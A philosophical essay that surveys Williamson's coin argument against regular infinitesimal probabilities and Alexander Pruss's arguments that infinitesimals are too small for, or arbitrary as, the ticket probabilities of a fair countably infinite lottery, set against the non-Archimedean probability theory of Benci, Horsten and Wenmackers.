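# Alexander Pruss's arguments against infinitesimal probabilities for fair infinite lotteries

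## Fair infinite lotteries and Williamson's coin argument of 2007

A fair infinite lottery draws exactly one ticket from infinitely many, numbered 1, 2, 3, …, each equally likely to win. Standard probability theory cannot describe such a draw, so some philosophers and mathematicians give each ticket an infinitesimal probability, a number greater than 0 but smaller than 1/n for every natural number n. Alexander Pruss, a philosopher at Baylor University, has published two main arguments against doing so. The first, from 2014, is that every infinitesimal is too small to be a ticket's probability of winning. The second, published online in 2018 and in print in 2021, is that nobody could have a reason to choose one infinitesimal over another. Before Pruss published either argument, the philosopher Timothy Williamson had made a different argument against infinitesimal probabilities in a 2007 paper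 about a coin that lands heads forever.

### From real numbers to infinitesimals

If every ticket in a fair infinite lottery had probability 1/1000, the first 1,001 tickets would have a combined probability of 1.001, which is impossible because no probability can exceed 1. Any smaller positive real number leads to the same problem once enough tickets are counted. The only real number left is 0, but some ticket is sure to win, so all the tickets together should have probability 1, and the zeros add up to 0. Giving every ticket probability 0 therefore violates countable additivity, the axiom that the probabilities of an endless sequence of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. Andrei Kolmogorov built this axiom into the standard theory in 1933. Bruno de Finetti preferred to drop it, keep the zeros, and add up only finitely many probabilities at a time.

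Giving each ticket probability 0 also violates regularity, the rule that only impossible events get probability 0. One reason to want regularity is that people learn by conditioning, which means dividing the probability of the hypothesis and the evidence together by the probability of the evidence. Suppose you hear that the winner is ticket 1, 2 or 3. *Infinitesimal Probabilities* (Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers 2018) points out that ticket 1 should now have probability 1/3, but the formula yields 0/0. And if you hear that ticket 7 has won, conditioning cannot raise its probability above 0. David Lewis wrote that "nothing with zero chance ever happens", and he wanted both objective chance and rational credence (degree of belief) to be regular.

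Assigning each ticket an infinitesimal probability ε seems to make a fair infinite lottery possible. Every ticket has a positive probability, and any finite number n of tickets has a combined probability of nε, which is still infinitesimal and so never exceeds 1. But this does not restore countable additivity, because the partial sums ε, 2ε, 3ε, … all remain infinitesimal and have no limit. Defenders of infinitesimal probabilities therefore need another notion of an infinite sum, such as the one Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers supply in their theory of non-Archimedean probability (NAP).

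Abraham Robinson made infinitesimals rigorous in the 1960s with the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers. Wenmackers, in a handbook chapter also called *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, describes how to build them from infinite sequences of reals. The real number r becomes the sequence r, r, r, …, and a comparison between two sequences counts as true if it holds at a "large" set of positions. A free ultrafilter determines which sets are large. Any set that omits only finitely many positions is large, as is the overlap of any two large sets and any set that contains a large one. Exactly one of any set and its complement is large.

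The terms of the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … are smaller than 1/1000 at all but the first thousand positions, so the number it represents is smaller than 1/1000. By the same reasoning, it is smaller than every other 1/n. It is also greater than 0, because all its terms are positive, so it is an infinitesimal. Its reciprocal, represented by the sequence 1, 2, 3, …, is an infinite whole number of the new system, a hypernatural number.

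The transfer principle makes these numbers usable. Under this principle, first-order truths about the reals (roughly, those that generalise over numbers but not over arbitrary sets of numbers) also hold of the hyperreals. For example, "If x = x/2, then x = 0" transfers. "Every non-empty set of natural numbers has a least member" does not transfer as it stands, because the set of infinite hypernaturals has no least member (subtracting 1 from any of them gives another infinite hypernatural). It holds only of internal sets, the sets to which the principle applies. All other sets are external, including the set of ordinary natural numbers within the hyperreal system.

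### Williamson's coin

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second, forever, and the tosses are independent. Let H(1…) be the event that every toss lands heads, and H(2…) the event that every toss after the first lands heads. Ten heads in a row have probability 1/1,024, and twenty have probability less than one in a million. The probability of H(1…) is lower than that of any finite run of heads, so if it is a real number, it must be 0. A defender of infinitesimals can reply that a positive infinitesimal is also lower than all of these probabilities. Williamson's argument is harder to answer because it doesn't take a limit.

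Let x be the probability of H(1…). H(1…) happens exactly when the first toss lands heads and H(2…) happens as well. The first toss is independent of the rest and has probability ½ of heads, so x is half the probability of H(2…). But Williamson argues that H(1…) and H(2…) are events of the same kind. Each toss in H(1…) can be matched one-to-one with the toss that follows it, and the two sequences have the same coin, intervals and required results. They differ only in that H(2…) starts a second later. So H(2…) should also have probability x. Hence x = x/2, and x = 0.

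By transfer, that last step also holds for the hyperreals. The infinite run of heads is possible but has probability 0, so regularity fails, and regularity was the main reason for introducing infinitesimals.

Williamson supports the equality with a second, identical coin, first tossed at the moment of the old coin's second toss. H*(1…) is the event that the new coin always lands heads. H*(1…) should be as probable as H(1…), because when the tossing begins doesn't affect a coin's chances. H*(1…) should also be as probable as H(2…), because from that moment the two coins are tossed in parallel, and the old coin's result one second earlier is irrelevant. It follows that H(1…) and H(2…) are equally probable. Anyone who wants x to be positive must reject one of the first two equalities.

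### Are the events alike?

Nobody in the exchange that followed disputes the halving. The quarrel is over the equality.

Ruth Weintraub replied in 2008 that the two events are not alike in every respect, because one includes the other. Only one outcome, heads on every toss, makes H(1…) true. Two outcomes make H(2…) true: heads on every toss, and tails followed by heads on every later toss. H(1…) is therefore a proper subset of H(2…), and a regular probability has to give H(2…) more, by exactly the probability of the extra outcome. Benci and colleagues, who think Weintraub's reply correct but incomplete, report the inclusion as H(2…) being a proper subset of H(1…). That is true of the tosses involved, since tosses 2, 3, 4, … are some of tosses 1, 2, 3, …, but probabilities attach to sets of outcomes.

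Inclusion explains why regularity and Williamson's equality clash, but it is a much weaker reason to give up the equality, as the second coin shows. Either coin can land heads throughout while the other does not, so H*(1…) neither includes nor is included in H(1…) or H(2…). Inclusion therefore gives no reason to reject the equality between H*(1…) and H(1…), or the one between H*(1…) and H(2…), when each is considered on its own.

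Colin Howson went further and denied that the events are isomorphic, first in 2017 and again in *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument* (Howson 2019). An isomorphism requires at least a one-to-one matching, which is impossible between a set of one outcome and a set of two. Howson thinks the second coin doesn't help either, because H(2…) is the disjunction "all heads, or tails and then all heads" rather than a copy of H*(1…).

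Parker (2019), in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability*, replies that Howson has matched the wrong things. Williamson meant physical occurrences, and the matching is between the tosses that make up one occurrence and the tosses that make up the other. One can split any event into alternatives by mentioning something irrelevant. For example, winning the lottery today can be described as either winning it and eating tuna for lunch or winning it and not eating tuna, but this description doesn't make the win any more disjunctive.

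I think Parker is right here, and the count of outcomes is shakier than Howson allows.

The number of outcomes in each event depends on what else the sample space (the set of all outcomes under consideration) records. If it records both coins, all three events contain infinitely many outcomes. H(1…) has one for every way the new coin might fall, H(2…) has two, and H*(1…) has one for every way the old coin might fall. These infinite sets can easily be matched one-to-one. H(1…) is no longer a singleton and H(2…) is no longer a pair, although nothing about the old coin has changed.

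Howson also complains that mathematicians had refuted Williamson long before 2007. In 1969 Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg constructed a probability that gives every point between 0 and 1 the same positive infinitesimal value and stays within an infinitesimal of ordinary length. Since endless sequences of heads and tails correspond to binary expansions of such points, Howson concludes that all the sequences can consistently have the same infinitesimal probability. That conclusion is correct, but Williamson claimed that regularity conflicts with a symmetry, and a consistent model that lacks the symmetry does not refute this claim. Howson grants that Bernstein and Wattenberg's probability lacks it, because sliding a set of points along the line may change the set's probability by an infinitesimal.

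Howson also considers the symmetry in its textbook form, which uses the shift, the operation that deletes the first toss of a sequence and moves the others up one place. For real-valued probabilities, a theorem guarantees that an event and its shifted counterpart are equally probable. H(2…) contains exactly the sequences that the shift turns into heads throughout, so the theorem makes H(1…) and H(2…) equally probable, both with probability 0. With infinitesimals the theorem fails, because H(2…) has twice the probability of H(1…). In a companion paper, *A Better Way of Framing Williamson's Coin-Tossing Argument* (2019), Howson accepts that the shift states Williamson's premise better than talk of isomorphism does, but maintains that the argument still fails because the violation is only infinitesimal and no experiment could detect it. Parker replied in 2021 that anyone who can accept infinitesimal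 errors has no need of infinitesimals, since the real-valued theory, including its zero probabilities, is already that accurate.

### One model or two?

Benci and colleagues locate the mistake elsewhere. To show it, they replace the coins with an urn of infinitely many tickets, one of which will be drawn fairly. Let p be each ticket's probability of being drawn. If one ticket is removed before the draw, the probability of each remaining ticket should rise to p/(1 − p), just as removing one ticket from ten raises the others from 1/10 to 1/9. But an urn with infinitely many tickets looks the same after the removal as before, so each remaining ticket should still have probability p. The two answers agree only if p² = 0, which implies p = 0 for hyperreals as well as reals.

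They argue that the two answers come from two models. In model A, the numbers 1, 2, 3, … label the original tickets, and each ticket has probability 1/ν, where ν is the infinite number that NAP assigns as the size of the set of natural numbers. If we remove a ticket and condition on its not winning, each remaining ticket has probability 1/(ν − 1), which is slightly higher. In model B, the remaining tickets are relabelled 1, 2, 3, …, and each has probability 1/ν again. So the probability before the removal in model A equals the probability after it in model B. This equality implies nothing about how the two probabilities compare within model A, but the contradiction requires both to be in that model.

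They treat the coin the same way. The count starts with the first toss in model A and with the second in model B. H(1…) in model A has the same probability as H(2…) in model B, and they say Williamson mistook this for an equality within one model. If a universe really consisted of these tosses, starting with toss 1, and the probabilities were objective, model A would be the right one for both events, and H(2…) would be twice as probable as H(1…).

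Parker accepts the logical point but denies that it undermines Williamson's argument. (Strictly, A and B are one mathematical model with two labellings, but this does not affect Parker's reply.) Rather than switching from one labelling to another, Williamson argued that the two events should have the same probability in any single accurate model because they are physically alike. By his standard, a model in which the two probabilities differ is inaccurate.

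That seems the correct verdict on the coin. The urn is a weaker case, as even Parker says. Removing a ticket differs from learning that it lost, and conditioning is a rule for learning. Regularity does imply that the combined probability of the remaining tickets rises from 1 − p to 1 when one is removed. But inferring that each ticket's probability rises requires something like countable additivity, which defenders of infinitesimal probabilities have already given up. The step from p to p/(1 − p) therefore needs its own argument, perhaps from the details of the drawing mechanism.

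### The premise that has to go

According to Parker, the principle behind the coin argument is that two events have the same chance if they differ at most in where and when they happen, or in which particular objects take part. This principle follows from the assumptions that the laws of physics are the same at every place and time, and that the laws and the local, qualitative circumstances together determine an event's chance. If rational credences track known chances, as Lewis held, the principle extends to credences.

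A defender of regularity who accepts the halving must therefore deny one of those assumptions, at least for infinite runs of tosses. Thomas Hofweber, who defends infinitesimal chances, denies that local circumstances and laws fix the chances. Benci and colleagues acknowledge that keeping regularity means giving up invariance under translation and rotation, but add that a scenario shifted in time has a new sample space. Parker argues that this doesn't help, because within any one regular model H(2…) is still more probable than H(1…), even though H(2…) is H(1…) shifted one second later.

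A defender of infinitesimal probabilities has to reject only the claim that, within a single probability function, shifting an event by one toss never changes its probability, even when the event depends on infinitely many tosses. Shifting an event that depends on only finitely many tosses still doesn't change its probability. For example, heads on tosses 1 to 10 and heads on tosses 2 to 11 both have probability 1/1,024, with or without infinitesimals.

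A related argument, which Parker also defends, needs only one throw of a dart to pick a point on a circle, so its conclusion cannot be blamed on an infinitely long experiment. We mark a starting point, then the point one radian further round, and so on forever. Because the circumference is 2π radians and π is irrational, no mark ever falls on an earlier one. Rotating the whole set of marks by one radian gives the same set without its starting point. If rotation never changes a probability, the starting point has probability 0. The argument assumes only that a perfectly symmetrical throw is possible, which is hard to deny for someone who already accepts that infinite lotteries are possible. It does not depend on the principle about physically similar events.

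In 2021 Parker used a similar case to rebut the appeal to inclusion. In a version for the circle, we divide the circle into seven equal arcs, each a little under 0.9 radians long, and group the marks by arc. A rotation of one radian moves the marks in each arc out of that arc, so each group and its rotated copy have no point in common. But if the starting point has positive probability, the rotation lowers the total probability of the marks, so it must change the probability of at least one group. A regular probability therefore has to assign different values to two sets of the same shape, neither inside the other, and Weintraub's relation of inclusion cannot explain the difference.

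Parker thinks it is unstable to hold that regularity fails for such symmetrical set-ups but holds elsewhere. Suppose we add a sensor to a lottery machine for which the missing-ticket argument works, and the sensor switches the machine to some other mechanism if a ticket is absent. The argument no longer applies to the modified machine. But when every ticket is present, both machines do exactly the same thing, so it would be strange if a ticket had probability 0 in one and ε in the other.

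In the lottery on 1, 2, 3, …, adding 1 to every odd number gives the even numbers, and adding 1 again gives the odd numbers without 1. If adding 1 never changed a set's probability, the odd numbers would be exactly as probable with ticket 1 as without it, and ε would be 0. A defender of ε must therefore accept that at least one of these steps changes the probability by an infinitesimal. This loss of symmetry is easier to accept than the one in the coin case, because adding 1 to a ticket's number is not the same as running a physical process a second later, and a lottery can give every ticket the same probability even if adding 1 changes the probability of some sets. Williamson's argument is strong against regularity as a rule for all chances. Against ε as the probability of a single ticket, it has force only if the urn has a physical symmetry like the coin's, which the missing-ticket argument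 has not yet shown.

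## Pruss's 2014 argument that every infinitesimal is too small

Pruss's 2014 argument does not rely on physical symmetry, so it applies to an infinite urn whether or not it resembles Williamson's coin. Pruss compares the lottery on 1, 2, 3, … with a larger lottery in which each ticket seems to have a better chance of winning. The best-developed reply comes from NAP, the theory of Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, so it helps to know first how NAP assigns a value to ε.

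### How each ticket gets 1/ν

*Fair Infinite Lotteries* (Wenmackers and Horsten 2010) starts from four intuitions about ordinary lotteries: all tickets are equally probable, every set of tickets has a probability, the probability of a set is the sum of the probabilities of its tickets, and it doesn't matter which number is on which ticket.

An infinite lottery can't satisfy all four intuitions. If relabelling never changed a probability, the multiples of 4, the remaining even numbers and the even numbers as a whole would be equally probable, because some relabelling turns any one of these sets into any other. But the first two sets together make up the third, so all three would have probability 0. The odd numbers would have probability 0 too, so the probability that some ticket wins would be 0. Wenmackers and Horsten give up the intuition about labels and keep the other three.

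They measure a set by counting how many of its members are among the first n tickets, for n = 1, 2, 3, …, and treating the resulting sequence as a single hypernatural number, the set's numerosity. For the set of tickets 3 and 5, the counts are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, …. They stay at 2 from the fifth position on, so the numerosity is 2. For the set of all tickets, the counts are 1, 2, 3, …, and this sequence represents the infinite number ν. A set's probability is its numerosity divided by ν. One ticket has probability 1/ν, a thousand tickets have 1000/ν, and the set of all tickets has ν/ν = 1.

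Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018), in *Non-Archimedean Probability*, first published in 2013, extend this treatment to sample spaces of other sizes. They give the resulting theory, NAP, four aims in a philosophical companion paper. One is regularity. Another is totality, which means that every set of outcomes has a probability. Perfect additivity requires the probability of a union of non-overlapping events to be the sum of their probabilities, however many events there are. Weak Laplacianism requires the theory to allow a fair lottery on a sample space of any size, as well as lotteries that favour some outcomes over others.

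NAP defines probabilities on an infinite sample space using its finite subsets. If we learn that the winner of a fair lottery belongs to some finite set of tickets, the probability of an event A is the proportion of those tickets that belong to A. The unconditional probability of A is the limit of these proportions as the finite sets grow toward the whole sample space. Unlike a limit in calculus, this limit always exists and can be any hyperreal number from 0 to 1. An ultrafilter determines the limit by specifying which collections of finite sets count as large. For any given ticket, the finite sets that include it must form a large collection.

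Ticket 7 makes up 1/k of a finite set of k tickets if the set includes it, and 0 if it doesn't. The sets that include ticket 7 form a large collection, so they determine the limit, which is 1 divided by the limit of k. The limit of k is the numerosity of the whole set, ν. The same calculation works for every ticket, so each has probability 1/ν.

### The cardinality argument

In *Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality* (2013), Pruss had already made precise an objection that Alan Hájek raised against regularity. Whatever range of values we allow for probabilities, infinitesimals included, some sample space is too large to have a regular probability with values in that range.

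To see why, suppose a sample space has more outcomes than there are probability values. The outcomes can be put in a well-order, an order in which every non-empty set of them has a first member. Each outcome then has a set of outcomes that come before it. Of any two such sets, one properly contains the other, and regularity requires the larger one to be more probable. So each set needs a different value, and there aren't enough values. Hofweber (2018), in *Cardinality Arguments*, takes the intended lesson to be that hyperreal numbers only move the problem to higher cardinalities, and argues that such arguments are mistaken.

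Benci and colleagues reply that the result assumes a range fixed in advance. NAP builds its range from the finite subsets of the sample space, so a larger sample space provides more values. They also describe a single hyperreal field that can serve every sample space below a certain enormous size, if an uncountable inaccessible cardinal exists. This reply answers the theorem, which in any case doesn't affect the lottery on 1, 2, 3, …, because the hyperreals contain far more values than that lottery has tickets.

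### The intuition pump

Pruss's next argument is about that lottery itself. Pruss (2014), in *Infinitesimals are too small for countably infinite fair lotteries*, begins with what he calls an intuition pump, which had already appeared in the second part of a blog series, *Why infinitesimals are too small to help with infinite lotteries* (2012).

Suppose a lottery has three tickets, one of which is sure to win, and someone says that each has probability 1/100. That is clearly too small, since three tickets could have 1/3 each. In an unfair infinite lottery, ticket 1 could have probability 1/2, ticket 2 could have 1/4, ticket 3 could have 1/8, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, and standard probability theory allows them. The fair lottery has the same tickets, and one of them is sure to win, but each ticket's probability, ε, is infinitely smaller than every probability in the unfair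 lottery. So ε seems too small for the same reason that 1/100 was.

A reader of the blog objected that an infinite stack of one-metre columns is no taller than an infinite stack of one-centimetre columns. Pruss agreed that this is right if we count by cardinality. But for a particular infinite hyperreal K, K metres is longer than K centimetres, and Pruss thinks this way of counting becomes relevant once we use infinitesimals.

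Benci and colleagues accept that any finite number of tickets has an infinitely smaller total probability in the fair lottery than in the lottery with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They deny that this must also hold for all the tickets together, because the two infinite totals are calculated differently. The total 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 is an ordinary sum from calculus, while the fair lottery needs the NAP sum, which is a limit over finite sets of tickets.

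This answer is incomplete, because the NAP sum also applies to the unfair list. In a footnote, Benci and colleagues calculate that the unfair list's NAP sum is 1 − 1/2^ν, which is infinitesimally less than 1. The fair lottery's is exactly 1. So the same operation gives the fair lottery the larger total, even though each of its tickets has an infinitely smaller probability than the corresponding ticket in the unfair one. A defender of ε therefore has to say that comparing two infinite lists term by term doesn't settle which has the larger sum.

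Finite lotteries make this easier to accept. In a fair lottery with 1,024 tickets, each has probability 1/1,024. The halving list gives more than that to tickets 1 to 9, the same to ticket 10, and less to the other 1,014. The fair lottery's larger probabilities on the later tickets offset its smaller ones on the early tickets. With 2^100 tickets, the two lists cross at ticket 100. The crossing point moves further out as the lottery grows, and the infinite lottery has none. The NAP total is extrapolated from the finite totals, so it preserves the later tickets' contribution, even though no ticket in the infinite lottery has a larger probability than the halving list gives it. The pump doesn't show that this extrapolation is wrong.

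### A larger lottery with better odds

Pruss's main argument, from the first part of the blog series, uses no infinite sums. Suppose each ticket in the lottery on 1, 2, 3, … has infinitesimal probability ε. Then 1/ε is infinite. Let M be an infinite hypernatural number far smaller than 1/ε, such as the one closest to its square root. With that choice, 1/M is roughly M times ε, so it is infinitely larger than ε.

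Suppose a second fair lottery has the tickets {1, …, M}. A fair lottery with ten tickets gives each ticket probability 1/10, and Pruss takes it as clear that this one gives each ticket 1/M. Every natural number is smaller than M, so the second lottery contains all the tickets of the first, plus infinitely many others, such as M, M − 1 and M − 2. Ticket 7 therefore has an infinitely better chance in the larger lottery than in the smaller one. That seems absurd, because adding tickets to a fair lottery shouldn't improve the chances of the tickets already in it.

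The extra tickets are uncountable. For each real number r between 0 and 1, multiply M by r and round down. Different values of r give different tickets, because the gap between any two of the products is infinite. Bottazzi and Katz (2020), in *Infinite lotteries, spinners, and the applicability of hyperreals*, point out, however, that Thoralf Skolem built countable extensions of the natural numbers in the 1930s, and in such a system {1, …, M} is countable too. They make this point against a later argument of Pruss's. It would not defend ε against the main argument here, which needs only the fact that the larger lottery contains all the tickets of the smaller one.

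A suitable M exists for every infinitesimal, so if 1/M is always the right value for the larger lottery, a ticket's probability in the lottery on 1, 2, 3, … must exceed every infinitesimal. As shown earlier, it must also be smaller than every positive real number. No hyperreal number meets both conditions. In 2012 Pruss wrote of these probabilities, "So there is nothing for them to be," and concluded that a fair lottery on the natural numbers is not a coherent notion.

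Kenny Easwaran made a similar argument about coin tosses in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (2014). Suppose an endless run of heads has infinitesimal probability δ. Choose an infinite M such that 2^M is smaller than 1/δ. A run of M heads should have probability 1/2^M, which is greater than δ. But M tosses include every ordinary toss, so whenever all M land heads, the endless run of heads has occurred too. The endless run should therefore have a probability of at least 1/2^M, so δ is too small. According to Benci and colleagues, Easwaran concluded that we may not compare probabilities on ordinary sample spaces with probabilities on hyperreal ones, not that the probability must be 0.

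### Where the value 1/M comes from

The reply of Benci and colleagues also relies on this comparison and on the distinction between internal and external sets. A sequence of ordinary sets represents an internal set, much as a sequence of ordinary numbers represents a hyperreal number. If the sequence m₁, m₂, m₃, … represents M, then the sequence of finite sets {1, …, m₁}, {1, …, m₂}, {1, …, m₃}, … represents {1, …, M}. A fair lottery on the nth of these sets gives each ticket probability 1/mₙ, and the sequence of these fractions represents 1/M. In every finite fair lottery, each ticket's probability is one divided by the number of tickets, so by the transfer principle each ticket in a fair lottery on {1, …, M} has probability 1/M.

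But this reasoning assigns probabilities only to internal sets of tickets, and the ordinary natural numbers do not form an internal set. By transfer, every non-empty internal set of hypernatural numbers with an upper bound has a greatest member. The ordinary natural numbers are all below M but have no greatest member. An internal theory therefore assigns no probability to the event that an ordinary number wins the larger lottery, and it includes no fair lottery on the ordinary numbers alone.

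We can't just add the missing probability, either. It would have to be greater than n/M for every ordinary number n, and at most L/M for every infinite L up to M, because {1, …, L} contains all the ordinary numbers. No number in that hyperreal system meets both conditions, since none is greater than every finite number and less than every infinite one. The same gap between the finite and infinite numbers arises in Pruss's main argument.

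NAP is an external theory and does give probabilities to such sets. For {1, …, M}, it again takes a limit over finite subsets, with a second ultrafilter and a larger range of values. The set {1, …, M} properly contains the natural numbers, so its numerosity, μ, is greater than ν. Each of its tickets gets probability 1/μ, which is less than 1/ν, so the extra tickets lower everyone's chances, as they should. Benci and colleagues conclude that the absurdity arises only from taking one probability from NAP and the other from an internal theory.

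Suppose ε is 1/ν and M is the square root of ν, rounded down. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents ν, so the sequence 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, … represents M. At the millionth position, the term for ν is 1,000,000 and the term for M is 1,000.

| | Ticket 7 wins the lottery on 1, 2, 3, … | Ticket 7 wins the lottery on {1, …, M} | An ordinary number wins the lottery on {1, …, M} |
|---|---|---|---|
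| Internal theory | no value | 1/M | no value |
| NAP | 1/ν | 1/μ, which is less than 1/ν | ν/μ |

Pruss's argument compares the 1/M in the first row with the 1/ν in the second. At the millionth position, this compares a lottery of 1,000 tickets with a lottery of 1,000,000, so 1/M is larger, as expected. Within the NAP row, ticket 7 has a better chance in the lottery on 1, 2, 3, … than in the lottery on {1, …, M}. Since ν is at least M², NAP gives each ticket in {1, …, M} a chance of less than 1/M², while the internal theory gives it 1/M.

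### What the reply costs

NAP avoids the contradiction because it does not require every fair lottery on tickets 1 to M to give each ticket probability 1/M. The rule still holds in NAP for every finite lottery. But in the example, a set whose last ticket is number M has more than M² tickets by NAP's measure of size.

Pruss's premise that a fair draw from {1, …, M} gives each ticket probability 1/M is more open to doubt than its resemblance to the ten-ticket lottery suggests. M is the size of the set only in the internal sense, which means that no internal one-to-one matching pairs the set with a shorter initial segment of the hypernatural numbers. Externally, the set is uncountable in the usual hyperreal systems, and it isn't obvious that a fair draw from uncountably many tickets should give each of them 1/M.

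In NAP, we can compare ticket 7's chances in the two lotteries, and the result fits Pruss's own principle that extra tickets never help, so the 2014 argument doesn't refute NAP. This reply is stronger than saying only that the two lotteries belong to different theories and can't be compared. If both draws could take place, we could sensibly ask which one gave ticket 7 the better chance. The argument does show that nobody can accept all three of the following: an infinitesimal probability for each ticket in the lottery on 1, 2, 3, …, the value 1/M for every lottery on {1, …, M}, and the principle about extra tickets.

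Giving up 1/M also weakens the case for 1/ν. Wenmackers and Horsten explain their probability through the internal lottery on {1, …, ν}. To find the probability of a set of natural numbers, they take its hyperreal extension, count the members up to ν, and divide by ν. If the set is infinite, its extension also includes infinite numbers. So ticket 7 gets 1/ν in the lottery on 1, 2, 3, … because it gets 1/ν in an internal lottery with many more tickets. But NAP gives each ticket in that larger lottery less than 1/ν. A defender of NAP therefore has to say that there are ν ordinary natural numbers but more than ν numbers from 1 to ν. This is consistent, but it makes 1/ν look less like the natural counterpart of 1/10 for ten tickets.

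*A Potential Problem for Alpha-Theory* raises a related objection to ν itself. It describes someone who performs one task for each natural number, at a rate of one every 1/ν hours. If there are ν natural numbers, the tasks should take exactly one hour, but they seem to take less. The paper argues that ν is too large a count of the natural numbers, because they are only a proper initial segment of the numbers up to ν. If so, 1/ν is too small a probability, which is also Pruss's conclusion.

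Bottazzi and Katz write that Benci and colleagues countered the 2014 argument, and they accuse Pruss of not taking the internal–external distinction into account. Pruss does show some awareness of it. In a note added later to the 2012 post, he says that the lottery on {1, …, M} is free of paradoxes only as long as we keep to internal functions and partitions. Bottazzi and Katz prefer internal models. They argue that nothing forces us to use the ordinary natural numbers to represent a process that goes on forever, and that a hyperfinite set may represent it as well.

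If we accept this, we can keep 1/M and drop the lottery on 1, 2, 3, … instead. But a lottery on {1, …, M} has a last ticket and tickets with infinite numbers. Wenmackers and Horsten had already said that such lotteries solve a different problem. An internal theory gives no infinitesimal chance for ticket 7 when every ticket has an ordinary number, so this defence does not refute Pruss's conclusion about that case.

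## Pruss's later argument that infinitesimal probabilities are arbitrary

Even if a ticket's probability should be infinitesimal, defenders of this view still have to say which infinitesimal it is. NAP assigns each ticket 1/ν. Pruss (2018), in *Underdetermination of infinitesimal probabilities*, argues that other infinitesimals would do just as well, because nothing about the lottery or about rational belief favours any one of them. An older objection was that nobody can specify which hyperreal system the probabilities belong to.

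### Specifying a hyperreal system

The older complaint, which Hájek made tentatively in 2003 and Easwaran more firmly in 2014, is that a person who claims to have a hyperreal credence seems unable to say what it is. The hyperreals are built using a free ultrafilter, and some of their values depend on which ultrafilter is used. For example, the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … equals 1 if the ultrafilter contains the set of odd positions and 0 if it contains the set of even positions. The usual proof that free ultrafilters exist relies on the Axiom of Choice and doesn't describe one. Easwaran adds that hyperreals draw too many distinctions. Intuitively, Williamson's two coins are equally likely to land heads on every toss from the second on, yet a regular hyperreal probability may have to rank one above the other.

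The choice of ultrafilter also affects the probabilities. In the lottery of Wenmackers and Horsten, the odd and even numbers each have probability exactly 1/2 if the even positions form a large set. Otherwise the odd numbers have 1/2 + 1/(2ν) and the even numbers 1/2 − 1/(2ν). Philip Kremer showed in 2014 that the probabilities of some sets vary far more than this, although Wenmackers and Horsten had thought that changing the ultrafilter would make only infinitesimal differences.

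To see how, take a set that contains ticket 1, omits 2 to 5, contains 6 to 23, omits 24 to 119, and so on, with a new block starting at each factorial. The set makes up 83% of the first 23 tickets, 16% of the first 119 and 86% of the first 719. The proportion swings ever closer to 0% and 100%, and because each further ticket changes it only slightly, it keeps returning close to every value in between. For any value, such as 10% or 90%, there is therefore a set of positions at which the proportion approaches that value, and an ultrafilter can count that set of positions as large. Depending on the ultrafilter, the same set of tickets can have a probability infinitesimally close to any real number from 0 to 1.

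This is a serious problem for anyone who wants every set of tickets to have a definite probability, but infinitesimals don't cause it. A real-valued theory that gives each ticket probability 0 and assigns a probability to every set requires the same choice.

Pruss rejects the charge that nobody can specify a hyperreal system, because Vladimir Kanovei and Saharon Shelah defined a particular one in 2004. Their construction uses a set of ultrafilters, which we can describe even if we can't single out one ultrafilter. Bottazzi and Katz correct a detail in Pruss's account, noting that the construction uses a maximal filter on a restricted collection of sets, not an ultrafilter on all subsets of an infinite set. Easwaran already knew of the result and notes that it assumes the Axiom of Choice. Without that axiom, it is consistent that no hyperreal system exists.

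But specifying a system doesn't specify a number within it. Pruss imagines that Alice gives an infinitesimal probability x to a coin's landing heads forever, while Bob gives it 2x. Both have consistent probabilities, so Pruss asks what would make Alice's choice the rational one. In a mailing-list message titled *internal/external distinction*, Rodríguez Caballero (2019) replies that Alice can't assign an infinitesimal at all, because Newton's infinitesimals are smaller than any assignable quantity, but accepting this means giving up the view that Pruss is attacking.

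### Two spinners

Suppose a pointer spins on a dial and stops at an angle from 0° up to, but not including, 360°. The spinner is uniform, and each angle has probability ε. A second device spins an identical pointer and displays twice its angle, subtracting 360° if the result is 360° or more. For example, the display reads 200° if the pointer stops at 100°, and 40° if it stops at 200°.

The displayed angle is uniform too. For example, a 10° arc on the display corresponds to two 5° arcs on the dial, so it has probability 10/360. But each reading on the display comes from two pointer positions, such as 0° and 180° for a reading of 0°, so it has probability 2ε. We therefore can't tell from a spinner's uniformity whether each angle has probability ε or 2ε.

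A defender of infinitesimals could say that the two mechanisms differ and that the probability depends on the mechanism. Pruss (2020), in *Independence, spinners and infinitesimals*, makes this harder to accept. Let X and Y be the angles of two independent uniform spinners, and let Z be their sum, again wrapped to stay below 360°. Learning X alone seems to tell us nothing about Z, so the two should be independent. When X is 0°, Z is 0° exactly when Y is. Hence

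P(Z = 0°) × P(X = 0°) = P(Y = 0°) × P(X = 0°).

If P(X = 0°) is a positive infinitesimal, we can divide by it and get P(Z = 0°) = P(Y = 0°). Exchanging X and Y gives P(Z = 0°) = P(X = 0°). So any two independent uniform spinners have the same probability of stopping at 0°, which contradicts the doubling example.

Pruss thinks the defender's best option is to deny that Z is independent of both X and Y. But that would mean that spinning a spinner again from where it stopped doesn't make its new position independent of the old one.

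### Multiplying the infinitesimal part

Pruss's Theorem 1 generalises the disagreement between Alice and Bob. Every finite hyperreal number is the sum of a real number, its standard part, and an infinitesimal part, which may be zero or negative. Pruss keeps the standard part of every probability and multiplies the infinitesimal part by a positive real number c:

P_c(A) = standard part of P(A) + c × infinitesimal part of P(A).

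With c = 2, the fair lottery changes as follows.

| Event | Original probability | Altered probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket 7 wins | 1/ν | 2/ν |
| Ticket 1, 2 or 3 wins | 3/ν | 6/ν |
| Any ticket except 7 wins | 1 − 1/ν | 1 − 2/ν |
| Some ticket wins | 1 | 1 |

The altered values still form a probability function. They remain additive because the standard part of a sum is the sum of the standard parts, and the same holds for the infinitesimal parts. Every possible event keeps a positive probability, because doubling a positive infinitesimal leaves it positive, and a positive real number stays positive after an infinitesimal change.

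By the theorem, the change also preserves every comparison between finite sums of probabilities with real coefficients. The comparison between two such sums depends only on the sign of their difference, z. The change replaces z by its standard part plus c times its infinitesimal part. If the standard part isn't 0, it determines the sign both before and after the change. If it is 0, z is infinitesimal, and multiplying it by the positive number c doesn't change its sign.

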